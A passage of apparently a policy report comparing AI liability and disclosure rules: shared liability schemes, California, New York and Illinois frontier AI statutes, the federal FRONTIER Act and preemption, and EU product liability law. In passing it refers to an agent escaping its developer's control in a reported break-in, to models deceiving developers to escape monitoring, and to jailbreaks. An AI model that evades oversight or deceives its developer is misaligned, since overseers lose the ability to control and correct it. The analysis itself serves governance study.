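A radiation leak is also easier to trace to its source than an AI-enabled cyberattack. A reactor stays in one place, where federal inspectors can visit it, and the government can revoke its license, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

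The license matters because Price-Anderson does little by itself to make a reactor owner careful. In the second layer, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. The owner may lose an expensive power plant in an accident, but a developer could still have a valuable model after it caused a disaster. Copying the payment layers for AI without the inspections would leave out much of what keeps nuclear power safe.

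### Making developers pay for one another

Ben Gil Friedman proposed "shared residual liability" while he was a law student. The developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first, normally until it had nothing left. The other frontier developers would then cover the rest. A formula would set each one's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He modeled the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay a failed insurer's claims.

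Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one causes a $100 billion loss. If all five pay everything they have, the victims are fully compensated, but the whole industry is bankrupt. Friedman recognizes that bankrupting even the responsible developer could do harm, for example if it was close to a breakthrough in safety. He suggests that the others might sometimes pay before it runs out of money, as a loan.

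He also claims that developers would monitor one another, because each could lose money through another's carelessness. The arithmetic partly supports this claim. The $200 million precaution would now save each of the other four developers $100 million, so they could contribute $50 million each to pay for it and still come out ahead. But the careless developer would still save only $100 million if it paid for the precaution alone, so it would not take the precaution unless the others intervened.

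That would be difficult, partly because each of the four developers would prefer the other three to pay. They would also have to find out that their competitor lacked the precaution, and developers guard their methods closely. An agreement among competitors could raise antitrust concerns, which Friedman suggests removing with an explicit exemption. The measures he names would not reward care either, since buying the precaution would not reduce a developer's computing power, model size or revenue.

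Friedman points out that large American law firms have formed mutual insurers even though they compete. But those firms chose to join, and they could have bought insurance elsewhere. The nuclear industry is a closer test. Trout notes that in 1975 Congress added a shared layer much like Friedman's scheme, but reactor operators created no effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

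They then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. A mutual insurer now requires its policyholders to belong. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Companies in the same industry can therefore discipline one another severely, but shared liability alone had not led them to do it. Trout thinks paying premiums in advance made a difference. The accident and the threat of tighter regulation also changed the operators' incentives, so we can't tell from this one case how much each cause contributed.

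Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on effective liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, the other developers face little risk.

### Asset requirements, funds and public money

A legislature could require developers to prove they have enough assets to pay for a disaster. In the example, the minimum would have to be $40 billion to make the precaution worth buying. Alphabet could meet that requirement, but most startups could not. Trout also objects that holding more assets would not change a developer's fear of losing the race or its founders' overconfidence.

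A compensation fund collects money from an industry in advance and pays victims from it. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for instance, relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel of oil. A similar fund for AI could pay people who cannot prove whose model harmed them, if its rules allowed that. But a careful developer would owe the same fixed levy as a careless one. Trout considers such funds worse for safety than any other form of insurance and would accept them only alongside strict regulation.

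The government could also promise to pay losses above a certain amount. It already does something similar for the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. Taxpayers cover the contractors' liability, which the law limits to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. The department can still penalize contractors for safety violations. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether governments should use public money to support private AI risks, because AI does not clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does.

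Free government backing would pay the victims but not change the developer's incentives. The developer would still count only its own $20 billion and skip the precaution. Trout suggests charging developers for the backing according to their risk. At a 1% chance of disaster, a fair price for covering the other $80 billion would be $800 million. The precaution would cut that price to $400 million and reduce the developer's own expected losses by $100 million. The developer would then gain the full $500 million from the precaution, so it would buy it. But to set the price, officials would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and notice when a developer had halved it.

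## What must developers disclose under American law, and what could Congress change?

The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell state officials about certain dangerous incidents. California has required this since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect in January 2027. No federal statute requires any of it. The main House bill would set stricter national rules and displace large parts of the state laws, but it would probably still allow ordinary negligence claims. None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026.

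### What California gave up

California's first attempt, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), went well beyond disclosure. The legislature passed it in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to shut them down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

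The penalties would also have been larger. If a violation injured people or damaged property, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $20 million for a model with $200 million in computing costs. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers, much as the Future of Life Institute now proposes for indemnities.

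Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models but requires much less of their developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of the new law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out that SB 53 omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits found in earlier proposals. SB 53 also does not ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety.

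The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced most of the act with California's approach.

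### How the three state laws compare

All three laws apply to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table is based on the texts of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

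| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
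| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Developer must register and pay fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can a member of the public sue over a violation? | No | No | No |

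In its safety framework, a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, and when it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover risks from models the developer's own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reason for it, within 30 days. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while Illinois requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording could give its Attorney General a better case against a vague framework.

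Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be very brief, because it needs only the developer's website, a way to make contact, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

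Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public may learn nothing about a powerful model until the developer releases it.

**Redactions.** A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and it must keep the original for five years. The laws do not require it to send the unredacted document to the state automatically, but the five-year rule could help a claimant in a lawsuit by ensuring that the original still exists.

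**Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, calls these protections "enhanced." In both states, they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a serious problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

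Large developers in both states must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and update them each month on the investigation. Developers must share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, except when a report accuses them. The resulting record that leaders knew about a problem could be valuable evidence in a later negligence case. New York's act has no comparable section.

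**Audits.** On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

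The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, including whether it followed its own framework, but not whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. If the framework requires one test of the model's hacking ability before release, a developer that runs that test complies, even if an expert would have wanted ten.

**Registration.** New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, and Illinois requires one every year. A private company must name anyone who owns at least 5% of it. New York's new office can also require more disclosures by rule, so the state's requirements may eventually go well beyond California's.

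### Incidents that developers need not report

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

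A developer could therefore discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under these laws to tell the state, if nobody had been hurt yet. The Hugging Face break-in would also be hard to fit into the definition. OpenAI lost control of an agent, but there is no report of physical injury, so officials would have to show that the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe.

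There is another gap when criminals use models for cyberattacks, because a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The intruder in the water case told the assistant what to do, so even a far more destructive attack of that kind might not qualify. The laws do cover a model that gives a human expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. California's 15-day deadline has received more attention than these definitions, but shortening a deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't have to report the incident.

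### Enforcement so far

In early December 2026, neither New York nor Illinois could enforce its law because neither law had taken effect. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect penalties under SB 53.

In the best-known accusation, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protection at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

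If OpenAI was right about its intended meaning, it followed its framework. But the dispute exposes a weakness in the statute. A developer writes the rules it has to follow, so it gains from leaving them vague. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 to have a court settle the meaning.

States have been more active under older laws. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied largely on consumer protection law, so they did not have to wait for a frontier AI statute to take effect. The new statutes add a more specific prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

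The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first penalty of $1 million would be 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and report incidents, but the statutes set civil penalties only for large developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. It uses both revenue and spending to identify large developers, and adds a higher tier for the biggest companies.

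| Developer | Threshold over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No financial threshold | Publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a framework, hire an annual auditor, register, report on internal risks |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

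A startup that has raised billions of dollars but earned little could fall within the federal bill's "large" tier yet avoid the heavier state duties. Conversely, a company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would need a framework in California but not under the federal bill.

The published framework would cover much the same subjects as the state versions. The Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for the framework within 180 days of enactment. These requirements could limit the vague drafting behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The department would decide how strict they are, because the bill does not set them.

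The annual audit closely follows Illinois's, often in the same words. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Very large developers would also face a second review by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. The IVO would assess whether the framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. For example, it could object that one hacking test was too few, even if the developer had run it as promised.

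An IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the findings, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. The developer would then report to the government and publish a redacted version of the assessment. If new information showed that an earlier approval was no longer valid, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

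The threat of losing their licenses is meant to keep IVOs honest. The government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. But the developer would choose and pay its IVO, which gives the IVO some reason to be lenient. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest, and congressional auditors would report each year on whether IVOs were independent.

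The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is also weak, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer had refused to buy a $50 million safeguard that would have halved the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected damage. A court applying ordinary negligence law would ask about that safeguard, as the court in the tugboat case asked about the radio. An IVO might recommend the safeguard anyway, but the definition would not require it to.

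A developer could also reject an IVO's recommendations. The bill penalizes developers for failing to hire an IVO, give the IVO access or respond to its report, but sets no specific penalty for declining to make the recommended changes. If the danger were imminent, however, the IVO would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then order the developer to stop training, releasing or using the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and an individual who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The rest of the federal government, including the president, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure.

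Ordinary violations could cost $1 million a day. A developer that published its framework 30 days late would risk a $30 million penalty, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. Federal and state attorneys general could both sue, but a federal suit would pause a state suit over the same violation.

The bill would require broader reporting than the state laws do. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, even if no one was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The bill also adds help with a cyber weapon to the definition of catastrophic risk, which would cover some attacks directed by humans.

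In other respects, the public could learn less. A developer could redact information about its "risk-prevention mechanisms," which could include much of what outsiders want to know, though it would have to give the government the unredacted version. The ban on false statements covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, whereas the state laws also cover statements made elsewhere.

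### How the June draft differed

Obernolte and Representative Trahan, who later proposed the CLAIM Act, had circulated a broader discussion draft in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also covered education, jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier AI provisions differ from the July bill in several important ways.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
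|---|---|---|
| Who needs an IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Only very large developers |
| What the IVO checks | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy, with a separate auditor for compliance |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders to stop a model | None | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Developer duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
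| Expiry | Three years | None |

For people seeking evidence, the June draft's whistleblower section is the most important provision missing from the FRONTIER Act. It would have protected any employee or contractor who reported a violation of federal AI law, and let them recover double back pay. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections in place, because rules against punishing employees do not regulate what the developer discloses, but those protections cover fewer people.

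The June draft also counted any failure of a model's risk mitigation measures as a reportable incident. This might have forced developers to report every successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). The July definition is more practical but would miss some warning signs.

Unless Congress renewed them, the June requirements and preemption would both have expired after three years, and states would have regained their authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose that authority until Congress changed the law.

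### What would happen to state laws and lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, some state AI law. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, or incident reports. The core duties of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all fall within these areas.

A state might argue that the word "new" exempts duties that already existed when Congress passed the law. A developer would answer that the bill bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements. The developer's reading better fits the purpose of a single national rule, but Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the laws it wants to displace.

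If the developer's reading prevailed, California could also lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before a federal one replaced it. The preemption section has no delayed start date, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. The company in the earlier example, with $600 million of revenue but only $800 million of AI spending, would never need a federal framework, and California could no longer require a state one.

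Even if a state loses the power to require developers to publish a framework, its courts may still be able to make careless developers pay damages. The FRONTIER Act preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. It gives developers no immunity, unlike Illinois's proposed SB 3444, which would protect them from some lawsuits if they published certain safety information.

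Claimants still face some risk. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when Congress displaces state "requirements," the word normally includes duties under tort law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word. A developer could argue that a lawsuit over its failure to warn the public about a catastrophic danger is an attempt to impose a new disclosure duty. The exception for general laws is a strong answer, but the June draft was clearer because it provided that its preemption section did not affect "any remedy existing under the common law of any State."

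A court can also find that a lawsuit conflicts with a federal program even when Congress has preserved tort claims in general. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. The Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit that would have required airbags in a car built under those rules. A very large AI developer might similarly argue that a jury should not demand safeguards that a licensed IVO had considered unnecessary. This argument would be weaker than Honda's, because the bill doesn't give developers a right to choose among safeguards. Congress could largely remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill that preserves all claims for damages.

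Unlike ordinary tort law, the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill targets frontier developers, so the exception for general laws would not protect it. The bill might still survive preemption, because a duty to pay for catastrophic harm is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident. The June draft preserved state laws on activities after deployment, so a court might have allowed a state to apply such a statute to a released model but not to one still in training.

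The two House texts would, however, make IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent. An injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's willful misconduct, not mere carelessness, caused death or serious physical injury. Given the limits on insurance, immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do this work, but keeping IVOs careful would then depend mostly on the threat of losing their licenses.

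Preemption would also change the evidence available in negligence lawsuits. A claimant can now use a violation of SB 53 to help prove negligence. If a federal law replaced SB 53, the claimant would have to rely on a violation of the federal law instead. The FRONTIER Act neither allows nor forbids this. Claimants probably could not sue under the Act itself, because it leaves enforcement to public officials and federal courts rarely infer a right to sue that Congress did not write into a statute. But a state court could still treat a violation of the Act as evidence of negligence.

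### Proposals that would create liability

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to change liability law directly. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle nationally the question that *Garcia* left open in most states. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill would displace only state laws that conflict with it, and states could adopt stronger protections.

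The AI LEAD Act would help the poisoned resident in the water case more than the FRONTIER Act would, because it would give the resident a claim for damages. The FRONTIER Act might produce audit reports and records of earlier incidents that the resident could use as evidence, but any penalty would go to the government.

In 2026, senators from both parties negotiated over a mixture of the two approaches. The talks stalled in September without agreement on the draft that Stan described, which paired a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. A federal duty of care could help victims if they could sue for breach of it. But victims could end up worse off than they are now if only the government could enforce the duty and the preemption clause also replaced state negligence law.

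Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act the following month. Her support for it is compatible with the preemption in the June draft, because Congress could set one national rule for what developers disclose and still expand the right to sue them. But any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### One national rule or many state rules

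The usual argument for preemption, that developers should not have to comply with 50 different laws, is for now stronger against future state laws than against the three existing frontier statutes. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state requirements, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three statutes follow the same core template. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* similarly advises developers to consider whether they can use their existing frameworks to comply in New York. A developer can meet most of the requirements of all three statutes by publishing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring one auditor.

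National security is a stronger argument for federal control. Commerce officials can work with intelligence agencies and see classified evidence about who is trying to steal or misuse models, which a state emergency office usually can't do. Only the federal government could realistically order a developer to stop using a model nationwide. A national rule would also keep one large state from setting policy for everyone else.

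The states' best argument is that they acted first and Congress is learning from them. California passed its law while federal proposals were still at an early stage. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May 2026, and nearly the same language appeared in the FRONTIER Act in July. If Congress had banned state AI laws in 2025, it would have had no Illinois text to borrow. The state laws have also attracted wider support over time. The California Senate voted 29 to 8 on a bill with only Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Illinois bill had many Republican sponsors, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

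State enforcement also protects against federal inaction, because state attorneys general could still act if an administration decided not to enforce a national law. The FRONTIER Act would partly preserve this benefit by letting them sue under federal law, but states could no longer respond to a new danger with a new disclosure rule. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

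In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. In December he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such burdensome laws.

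An executive order can't cancel a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate commerce too heavily or by compelling speech. The frontier disclosure laws would be harder to challenge on commerce grounds than a law that favored local companies, because they apply the same duties to developers from every state. The order might still discourage legislatures that need the broadband money.

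Congress could also get much of the uniformity it wants without preempting state law. New York's regulator may let developers meet its incident reporting requirement by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the whole state act by complying with a federal law that the state recognizes as equivalent, if that law includes independent audits. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reports and annual audits might well qualify. States could then defer to a strong federal law while keeping the power to enforce their own rules if Congress weakened it.

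## How does European law combine compensation with disclosure?

From December 9, 2026, European law makes the manufacturer of a defective AI product pay for injuries even if it was careful. It also lets courts presume a defect when the manufacturer withholds evidence. Separate rules require frontier developers to report their models' risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The AI Office keeps most of those reports confidential, but an injured person can ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copies.

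The compensation rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs products already on the market. A model released in November 2026 would therefore probably stay under the old rules until its developer substantially changed it.

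### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, which settles for Europe a question that *Garcia* left open in most American states. Its preamble names AI systems and covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A free chatbot also counts if a company offers it in the course of business.

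However, information does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper, holding that incorrect health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Its health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong answer to that column. A claimant could reply that the chatbot generated the answer itself, and that under the directive's preamble a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour."

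The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the hobbyist is not. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a frontier developer that gives away a model's weights to attract business. The developer would have trouble using the exclusion if its license restricted who could use the model, since the preamble describes open-source licenses as open to anyone.

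Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can't fix a defect by warning about it. But victims have to establish a defect, so the directive is less strict than Weil's proposal to make developers pay for all the harm their models cause.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defense may help makers of opaque models less than it appears to, because the test covers what anyone knew, not just the manufacturer, and researchers regularly publish ways around models' safeguards. The defense also varies by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

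### Evidence and presumptions

American claimants often can't justify a request for documents without already knowing what they contain. Under the directive, a claimant needs only enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict who sees trade secrets, and it can make the defendant compile new documents or present technical evidence in a form the claimant can understand.

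This disclosure duty is a large change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond existing Belgian law, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The firm also warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

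- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically do. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The preamble gives AI as an example of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

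These rules reduce a developer's incentive to hide a damaging test result, because hiding it could lose the developer the case. They do less to reduce the incentive to skip the test, since a developer can't disclose a result that doesn't exist. The claimant would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

### Component makers and modified models

In the water case, the software company would count as the manufacturer of the maintenance assistant, and the developer as the maker of a component. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the resident could sue either company for the whole loss. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the assistant's design or in the software company's instructions.

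No contract can reduce what the resident recovers. But the directive doesn't stop the two companies from shifting the cost between themselves, so the indemnities in developers' standard terms could still leave a small deployer paying. One provision lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree in advance not to seek repayment from that firm. This protects small software firms only as suppliers, so it doesn't help a startup that buys access to a frontier model.

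A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as a manufacturer. This would cover a startup that downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and sold the result. The startup could avoid liability only by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed. If a company instead fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers, the modified model stays within the developer's control because the developer permits the change. The developer then can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after release.

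### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and the man whose agent bought a Davos sponsorship could not claim because he lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

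The directive could make developers pay far more for deaths and injuries than the old law did. The 1985 directive let countries cap the total a manufacturer owed for injuries from identical products, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive forbids such caps. If the liable companies are insolvent, countries may use compensation schemes to pay victims, preferably without public money, but they don't have to create any.

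### Countries that have missed the deadline

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by December 9. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft laws. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4.

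The delay matters because an injured Austrian can't sue a private company directly under a directive. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed. If that failed, the victim might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for legislating late.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let each country define fault but made fault involving AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's behavior.

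This presumption would have helped people whom the product directive leaves out, such as a job applicant who suffers discrimination because an employer carelessly used a biased screening tool. It could also have helped the poisoned resident sue a company that carelessly used an AI system made by someone else.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for AI liability rules because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The issue returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake," and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a new liability act that would cover testing and development.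 Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

The summer's break-ins show why critics want more than the withdrawn directive. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), says that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when developers run experiments that can cause harm. The directive would have helped a hacked company only a little, because it would not have changed which losses national law compensates. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing addresses the problem more directly, but it would also have to say which losses qualify for compensation. Kokalari's answer doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act gives victims no right to damages.

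### What developers tell the AI Office

The AI Act regulates any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk," meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk in models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking.

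A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office some other adequate way of complying. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15.

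| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the data used to train the model | The public |
| The model's capabilities and limits | Businesses that build on the model |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request |
| Full safety framework and model report | The AI Office |
| Summaries of the framework and report | The public, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Serious incident reports | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

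The first three rows come from the Act, and the next two from the code. The Act requires incident reports, and the code sets their deadlines. Developers can leave sensitive commercial information out of the public summaries. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish the framework itself, so a European claimant may learn more from a developer's Californian disclosures than from its European ones.

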